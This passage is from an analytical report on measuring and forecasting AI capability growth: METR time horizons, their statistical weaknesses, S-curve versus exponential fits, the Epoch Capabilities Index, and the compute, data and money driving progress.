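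The horizons of individual models are much less certain than that. The table below gives METR's estimates for some models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the rest are from Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
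| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow and had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, and it had few that were long enough for the best models to fail.

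METR published its next report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. Growth on the checkable tasks was still exponential, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

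Both articles give four months as the doubling time on METR's original chart. The March 2025 paper gave seven months, and four months matches the later estimate for the period since 2023. A doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that the pace has barely changed when compared with four months, but that it has nearly doubled when compared with seven. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they have different starting dates.

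### Extending the line to a month of work

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. Reaching a horizon of one month of full-time work, which METR counts as 167 hours, would take log₂(167/5), or about 5.1, more doublings. That would take 36 months, until November 2028, if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 18 months, until May 2027, if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR's March 2025 paper projected a one-month horizon in 2030.

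The faster rate has predicted the past year better. At the old rate, the horizon would have grown from five hours in November 2025 to about 16 hours a year later. Instead it reached about 40 hours, a working week. That is three doublings in at most twelve months, or four months or less per doubling. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too conservative, and the November 2026 figure is already at her 80th percentile.

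A 40-hour horizon needs 2.1 more doublings to reach one month. Counting from November 2026, that would take until the summer of 2027 at the faster rate and early 2028 at the slower one. These dates are about seven months apart. A year earlier, they would have been eighteen months apart. If the 50% and 80% horizons stay as far apart as they were for GPT-5, reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50% would take another 2.5 doublings, which is 9 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower.

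This arithmetic assumes the line stays straight, and the existing data can't show whether it will. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of Time Horizon 1.1, fits four reasonable curves that match past results equally well but give very different forecasts.

The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take a person months involve other people. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none. In its January 2026 list of limitations, METR says there is no right answer, because no task in the set involved going back and forth with a person.

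### How far to trust the numbers

The biggest weakness is the shortage of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. In a second analysis, on the effect of modelling assumptions, METR (2026) finds that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because the largest values in any set of noisy measurements tend to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

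Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change a result substantially. When METR removed its public tasks, about 15% of the total, most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop was random noise due to the small number of tasks.

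The shape of the fitted curve can also affect the estimate in a counterintuitive way. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Under the formula, a strong agent almost never fails a very easy task, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR also tried about ten other reasonable curves, which gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

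METR generally replies that errors like these matter much less for the doubling time. The tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a few errors of a factor of two or three hardly change the slope of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November by carrying the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

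If every human time is too long by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On the logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up by log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but doesn't change its slope, so the estimated doubling time stays the same. Correcting the error would delay the one-month threshold by about 4 months at the faster rate and 8 at the slower.

An error that grows with the length of the task is more serious, because it changes the slope. Tom Cunningham, who also works at METR, points out that if METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the true trend steeper than the chart shows. This can't be tested with the public data. ErnestScribbler also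 found that counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal jumps on the chart mean equal gains in ability. They estimated how hard each task is for AI from the pattern of successes and compared this with how long the task takes people. The two mostly rise together, but difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress of 2023 and 2024 took place in this flat stretch, so it looks less impressive. The growth since early 2025, when the horizon passed an hour, is less affected. A month before METR published results with longer tasks, Nguyen and Fithian also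 warned that such tasks might bring another unusually flat or steep stretch.

AI companies' training choices could also inflate the measure. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argued that a developer could raise its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests, and a critic in Transformer said that the leading companies fine-tune aggressively for benchmarks of this kind. METR largely agrees, since companies use verifiable tasks like its own for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which it says is hard. The comparison with private tasks addresses only the narrower worry that models have memorised the test. A model can improve at private tasks by practising on thousands of similar ones. This is a real gain in ability, but it may not extend to work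 that nobody can turn into training tasks.

Time horizons can be far shorter outside software. Using the same method, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software companies, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons at 80% reliability extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work.

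METR replies that it found similar exponential growth in the other domains, starting from different levels. If that is right, even a gap of 40 to 100 times is only a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about 19 to 24 months at the faster rate and three to four years at the slower. The critic in Transformer doesn't accept METR's finding as independent support, because many of the human times in those domains are also guesses and the companies train for those benchmarks too. The method hardly works in some domains, because a time horizon has little meaning where human time doesn't predict what an AI can do. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success at understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study with the same result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

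METR's measure may also understate progress. People fail at long tasks more often than at short ones, so an agent that completes half of all week-long tasks may be close to matching a human expert. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing the agent's success rate with that of people at each task length, instead of using a fixed 50% threshold. By this standard, its forecast was that AI would match human software horizons in early 2026, or in late 2026 if compared with a stronger group of people. But METR's data are poorly suited to this comparison because people failed some tasks for irrelevant reasons.

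### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many of these problems come from the human times, so a measure that doesn't use those times is a valuable check. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A plain average wouldn't work because few models have taken the same tests. Nobody ran 2020 models on the hardest tests of 2026, and the older tests are so easy that the best 2026 models would get nearly everything right.

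*Item-response theory*, the statistical method examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams, can also compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic function, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Each model has one *C* for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one *D* and one *α* for all models. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

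Models that take both old and new benchmarks link the two. Suppose that model X scores 50% on an old benchmark and model Y scores 90%. On a newer benchmark, Y scores 10% and model Z scores 50%. For simplicity, let *α* be 1 for both benchmarks. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so Y is 2.2 units above X. Similarly, Z is 2.2 units above Y. Z is therefore 4.4 units above X, although X and Z have not taken the same benchmark. Z would score about 99% on the old benchmark, and so would any better model, so that benchmark alone could not distinguish them. The estimate for Z depends on Y, so if Y's developer had trained it specially for the old benchmark, both Y and Z would appear too far above X.

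The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Nguyen and Fithian note that Epoch AI can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie the scale to anything outside them, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret. Ten points do not correspond to any number of hours or jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

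The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The trend is roughly a straight line in each period, which is consistent with METR's exponential growth because the two formulas have the same form, with log *h* in METR's taking the place of *C* in Epoch AI's. A constant number of points a year on the ECI is therefore like a constant number of doublings a year in the time horizon. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own data to estimate each system's ability on an abstract scale, and after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's published trend.

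The ECI doesn't use estimates of how long tasks take people, so its change of slope in 2024 makes it unlikely that the acceleration on METR's chart is only an effect of errors in those estimates. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence against the objection that AI companies train for the tests, because they can also train for the benchmarks in the ECI.

The slope may have changed a second time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an investigation in which METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. Using an index of the same kind, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public models alone, one could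 argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

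## Whether the trend is exponential or levelling off

The dates for a one-month horizon assume that the line on METR's chart stays straight, which is step 3 of the argument. No quantity grows exponentially forever. Many follow an *S-curve*, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. In an epidemic, cases multiply until there is hardly anyone left to infect. In February 2026, three researchers argued that AI's growth had already begun to slow, and the curve they fitted implies a ceiling of a few hours. Models have since well exceeded it. A weaker version of their argument, that growth lasts only as long as new methods keep arriving, has not been refuted.

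### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

An S-curve for the time horizon *h* at time *t* has the formula

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the growth rate at the start, and *m* is the turning point, when *h* has reached half of *K*. The curve gets steeper every month until the turning point, then gets flatter. Long before the turning point, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to K·e^(−rm)·e^(rt), which is ordinary exponential growth.

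The ceiling and the turning point affect this early stretch only through the product K·e^(−rm). Doubling the ceiling and delaying the turning point by one doubling time leaves the product unchanged. A curve that levels off soon at a low ceiling therefore fits the early data as well as one that levels off later at a high ceiling.

The table compares three invented curves. All start at about one hour and at first double every four months. One is a pure exponential, and the others are S-curves with ceilings of 64 and 640 hours.

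| Month | Exponential | Ceiling of 64 hours | Ceiling of 640 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 12.8 | 15.6 |
| 20 | 32 | 21 | 30 |
| 24 | 64 | 32 | 58 |
| 28 | 128 | 43 | 107 |
| 36 | 512 | 57 | 284 |

The S-curve with the lower ceiling reaches its inflection point in month 24. Until then, it is never more than a factor of two below the exponential, which is about the usual error METR gives, in either direction, for one model's horizon. By month 36, the exponential is nine times as high as that curve. In month 12, the two S-curves are only 11% apart although their ceilings differ tenfold, so an 11% measurement error could change the estimated ceiling from 64 hours to 640.

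If the trend is an S-curve, the line on METR's logarithmic chart should start to bend before the turning point. The curve's percentage growth rate is r(1 − h/K), so it has fallen by a quarter when the horizon h reaches a quarter of the ceiling K, and by half at the turning point. Seeing the bend takes several accurate measurements close together, and METR's are not very accurate or very close together.

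### The case for a turning point in June 2025

In its March 2025 paper, METR considered an S-curve and dismissed it because the fitted turning point lay far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, repeated the exercise with newer data. They used the horizons of 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The S-curve with the smallest average squared error had its turning point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

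The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues say that the two curves are not directly comparable. They fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so scoring both in minutes favours the S-curve. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and both curves were scored on the data used to fit them.

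When horizons range from seconds to hours, the choice of scale greatly affects how well a curve appears to fit. An S-curve with the same turning point, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an early doubling time of about three months matches the recent models roughly as well as the published curve. But it puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at about 20 seconds, while METR's figure was 5.4 minutes. Measured in minutes, that error is about five and adds less than 2 to the average squared error across 15 models. On a logarithmic scale, the error is about four doublings.

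METR's general reply to people who propose logistic curves is that it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing, and that when the data cover only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second point is correct, but it also means that METR's chart can't rule out a ceiling just above the latest model's result. Ge and colleagues accept that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are.

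### What later models did to the curve

An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the turning point, so the June 2025 curve implies a ceiling that can be tested. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. The value in early June was therefore a little over 100 minutes, which puts the ceiling at about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours.

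Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it, with a horizon that METR measured at 289 minutes. METR used the original tasks, so this comparison needs no correction for the change of task set. The result was published on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the model is not among the 15 they included. This single measurement proves little because its 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

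Opus 4.6, in February 2026, is a stronger test. METR measured it on the updated tasks, which had raised the horizons of some recent models. GPT-5's rose the most, by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives about 5.4 hours, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a figure of about 7 hours for private tasks alone, which is still a third above the adjusted ceiling. Only the bottom of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, falls below it. By November 2026, models were finishing tasks that take a person a working week, which put the horizon at about seven times the adjusted ceiling.

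The single S-curve with a turning point in June 2025 is therefore wrong. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows the next model's result far above the curve and concludes that a trend needn't bend at the moment somebody analyses it. Ge and colleagues nevertheless now make their argument more confidently. The machine-learning conference ICML lists it as a position paper, *Position*, whose subtitle replaces the original question with the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract still places the turning point in the past.

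Evidence against one S-curve doesn't rule out the others. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves equally well, and one of them is a saturating curve. The horizon reaches one month in September 2028 on average under the exponential and in November 2027 under an accelerating curve, but it almost never gets there under the saturating curve. A METR staff member objected that the analysis left out AI models from before 2023, and he expected that including them would favour an exponential or something slightly faster. The author added them, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

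A trend can also appear to level off because the test has a ceiling. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) observed in July that the best models had reached the top of the range METR's tasks could measure. If METR had kept plotting results from the same tasks, its chart would have levelled off even if the models were improving as fast as ever.

### Growth that depends on new methods

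Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why the record might look exponential when no single technology grows that way. They divide a model's ability into two parts. *Base* ability comes from pretraining and from any later training that doesn't involve reasoning. *Reasoning* ability comes from training a model to write out intermediate steps, which began in earnest with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In their model the parts multiply:

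horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two gammas are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for a model that doesn't reason. Multiplication makes sense because reasoning helps a weak model little but makes a strong one much stronger. Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time. Ge and colleagues fitted the whole statistical model to the agents' successes and failures on METR's tasks, which put the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, base ability was already slowing in 2025, but the rapid rise of reasoning concealed it.

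They also tried other shapes for the two parts. The average squared error was 204 with S-curves, 512 with flexible curves and 2,875 with exponentials. They take this as a sign that S-curves are the more plausible choice within their model. But the single S-curve had an error of less than a seventh of 204, and later models still proved it wrong, so a low error on past data is a poor reason to trust a forecast.

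A theorem in the paper explains how S-curves can add up to something that looks exponential. Take *k* S-curves with evenly spaced turning points and multiply them together:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Before the first turning point, the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last turning points, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

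Suppose three methods are improving together, and each alone would double the horizon every 12 months. Together they multiply it by eight in a year, so it doubles every four months. When one method levels off, the doubling time becomes six months. When another does, it becomes 12 months, and when the last one does, growth stops. On a logarithmic chart with a few noisy points, the four-month and six-month stretches could easily look like one straight line.

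This theorem doesn't describe METR's record, however. The growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each S-curve's own growth rate falls from the start. METR's growth rate rose, with the doubling time shortening from about seven months to about four. The two-part model allows for an increase because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing until it arrives and then raise the growth rate. So stacked S-curves are compatible with the acceleration of 2024 only if new curves are added over time.

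The two-part model's dates have not held up well either. Its forecast follows METR's old seven-month trend closely until about 3 July 2026, then levels off. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes gives about 6.4 hours for early July. Both parts had passed their turning points by then, so each could at most double again, which puts the limit below 26 hours. The week-long tasks of November exceed that limit. If the correction for the new tasks were as large as GPT-5's, the limit would rise to about 40 hours. But 26 hours was already generous, because base ability had passed its turning point 19 months earlier and had much less than a doubling left.

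*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* also provides some direct evidence about base ability. It tests the model on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out any reasoning, known as chain of thought (CoT). GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while the earlier GPT-5.5 had done so on four. Ability without reasoning was evidently still improving in 2026, well after the date when the two-part model shows it slowing down.

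The general idea could still be right, because it doesn't depend on those dates. If each new method multiplies the horizon by ten before it is exhausted, a four-month doubling time requires a new method like reasoning about every 13 months (ten is 3.3 doublings). A straight line on METR's chart would then reflect new methods arriving at that rate, and extending it would assume that they will keep doing so. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to others.

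### Forecasts checked against what happened

Another way to judge extrapolation is to see how forecasts that named a date have turned out. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Her forecast is unusually easy to check because she published her numbers and her starting point, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 in case the faster recent pace was the true trend.

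Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, published five weeks after Cotra's forecast, accounted for 1.3 of them. She didn't take the figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She then changed her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. That may prove too high, because reaching 100 hours from November's 40 would take another 1.3 doublings in a single month.

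In her forecasts for 2025, she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark in a forecasting survey but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She expected it to reach about $17 billion, and it came to about $30.5 billion. Her mistakes go in both directions, so they don't support a rule that forecasters are always too cautious.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought that progress might suddenly become very fast. He reassessed this in August in the nonprofit's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). A sudden acceleration might have brought an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, but without a very large jump. He suspected that o3 might have caused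 a one-time bump, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

He was right about the previous eight months but too cautious about the next fifteen. At 170 days per doubling, a 40-hour horizon would have arrived in the spring or summer of 2027, depending on which of METR's two figures for GPT-5 is the starting point. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he put his probability for the same date at just under 30%. He had been most wrong about large software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected horizons on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought the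 ratio was about 20. He also thought that the models' judgment was improving much more slowly than their ability to work as agents.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the same correction, cutting two forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. These revisions are not independent evidence, since everyone was reacting to the same few models.

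Forecasts of a slowdown have had less support so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to the old seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers had finished rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. A commenter added that the 80% horizon seemed to have slowed already after o3, which would matter a great deal to employers because they need reliable work. However, when METR tried other curves, recent models' 80% horizons rose by up to 100% and their 50% horizons fell by up to 35%, so much of the gap between the two trends may come from the shape of the fitted curve. The 50% horizon shows no slowdown through November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

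### How trends in other technologies have fared

Forecasts about AI cover only a few years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) covers a longer period, using historical data, mostly on costs, for 53 technologies. It models each technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random change whose effect is permanent. To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts using only the data available at earlier dates and compared them with what followed. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as much as the model predicted.

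In the simplest version, someone who estimates the drift from *m* years of data and forecasts *τ* years ahead should expect a typical error of

s × √(τ + τ²/m)

where *s* is the size of a typical yearly surprise. The first term under the root is the build-up of surprises. The second is there because the drift is itself an estimate, and an error in it grows with every year of the forecast. With seven years of data, the typical error is 1.07*s* one year ahead, 2.9*s* five years ahead and 4.9*s* ten years ahead. The full version also lets one year's surprise carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

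Suppose AI time horizons typically grow by one doubling more or less than expected each year. A five-year forecast would then typically be off by 2.9 doublings, or a factor of seven to eight. If growth continues at four months per doubling, a given horizon would arrive about a year early or late, so even a large error in the predicted horizon shifts the date only modestly. But this calculation assumes a random walk with drift, which has no ceiling, and costs can keep falling long after a technology has stopped gaining new abilities.

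*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart of solar power forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Year after year, the forecasters expected growth in new solar installations to level off, but it continued at about the same rate. They were right that growth must eventually stop, but they had no good way to tell when.

The speed record for aircraft rose for decades before levelling off. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to more advanced engines, and each type improved quickly before approaching its limits, which is the stacked S-curve that Ge and colleagues describe. The record reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976 and has not been broken since. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains that people lacked the will to develop something better, for economic and regulatory reasons. Someone forecasting the record in 1970 would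 have needed to know about airlines' costs and governments' priorities as well as engines.

The same essay recommends that people who know nothing about what drives a trend assume it will continue for about as long as it already has. On one simple version of this rule, a trend that is *a* years old has a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*) of ending within the next *b* years. AI's rapid growth since 2019 was about seven years old when the essay appeared, which gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. But the faster growth that began in 2024 is only about three years old, which gives 2/5, or 40%. The right starting date depends on what caused the change in 2024 and whether that cause is still at work, which the rule doesn't take into account.

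## What drives the trend, and whether AI now speeds it up

The acceleration in 2024 probably came from a new way of training models. Epoch AI traces it to a few months when developers began using much more reinforcement learning, released the first reasoning models, and let models use more computing power on each answer. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a programming test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

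Besides reinforcement learning, the trend depends on computing power, data, algorithms and money. All of these could keep growing for a few more years, though money and supplies had become tight by late 2026. AI may also be speeding up the research that improves it. The evidence for this is ambiguous at OpenAI and fairly strong at Anthropic, although most of Anthropic's evidence is secret.

### Computing power, and the electricity and money behind it

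Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an earlier estimate that better algorithms account for 46% (range 31–71%) of the growth in time horizons, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest. If computing power stopped growing while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to about nine (4 ÷ 0.46). Models would then take about 18 months instead of 8 to get from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take a month. These estimates are optimistic because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

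Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that a company could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. The largest training runs could therefore keep growing about fourfold a year until then. Of the limits on computing power that Epoch AI considered, electricity and chip production were the tightest.

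Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly than fourfold a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects it to double by 2030, or about 15% a year. Slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding data centres back. The agency's solar forecasts were too low for years, and this one may be too low as well. Training runs can grow faster than the electricity supply for a while, because new chips do more calculations per watt and a company can devote more of its chips to its largest run, until it is using all of them.

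Memory chips have a similar limit. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the world's memory production capacity (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). These buyers can at most double their share. After that, their supply can grow only as fast as manufacturers build factories.

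Money may run short before either. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold yearly rate in early 2026. The companies spend revenue on chips to build better models, which bring in more revenue. But by the third quarter, Anthropic's quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47%, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company took in $17 billion that quarter and disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

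Those commitments equal thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, Anthropic would take in that much within two years. So the spending makes sense only if growth continues, and growth partly depends on the spending. Investors have become more doubtful about this, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) lists their worries as financing, the returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. If investors stopped funding AI, the effect on models would be delayed, because companies would still have the chips they had already bought.

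Falling costs make up for some of this. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A company can therefore run many more agents on the chips it already owns, though this alone doesn't improve its best model.

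### Data, algorithms and reinforcement learning

A developer can also get more out of the same computing power by using better training text or a better recipe for the model, such as a different arrangement of the network. To measure the two effects separately, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computing power, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

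Together these make a 44-fold gain over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues assume from better algorithms. The difference may be due to size. GPT-4 took about two million times as much computing power as the models in this experiment. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from carefully chosen text, while better recipes, according to Patel and Han, mainly helped by stopping very large training runs from breaking down.

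If data matters as much for large models, progress could stall when companies run out of it. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections draw on the whole internet and use trained filters to pick the useful pages, but the supply of text is limited, and so are the gains from filtering it. Companies now also train on text that models write. Patel and Han didn't test how well this works, and they say they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

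Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model even when pretraining does not. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning, and it is larger than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

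Some of this growth may not be repeatable. Suppose a company uses 1% as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and this percentage rises tenfold a year. After two years, the two use equal amounts. From then on, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total computing power unless pretraining shrinks. Companies also have to keep finding new tasks for the models to practise on.

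### How AI research could speed itself up

All these inputs depend on people to some extent, since researchers choose the data, invent the algorithms and design the practice tasks. If AI takes over part of that work, better AI leads to faster research, which leads to better AI. Whether the result is a lasting acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, starts from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

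g = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *g* is its growth rate, *R* is the amount of research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research effort, growth slows as *A* rises, because researchers use up the easy ideas. For example, a developer can remove the duplicate pages from its training text only once. AI companies have kept up the pace by hiring, and staff numbers at the leading ones have grown about 2.4-fold a year.

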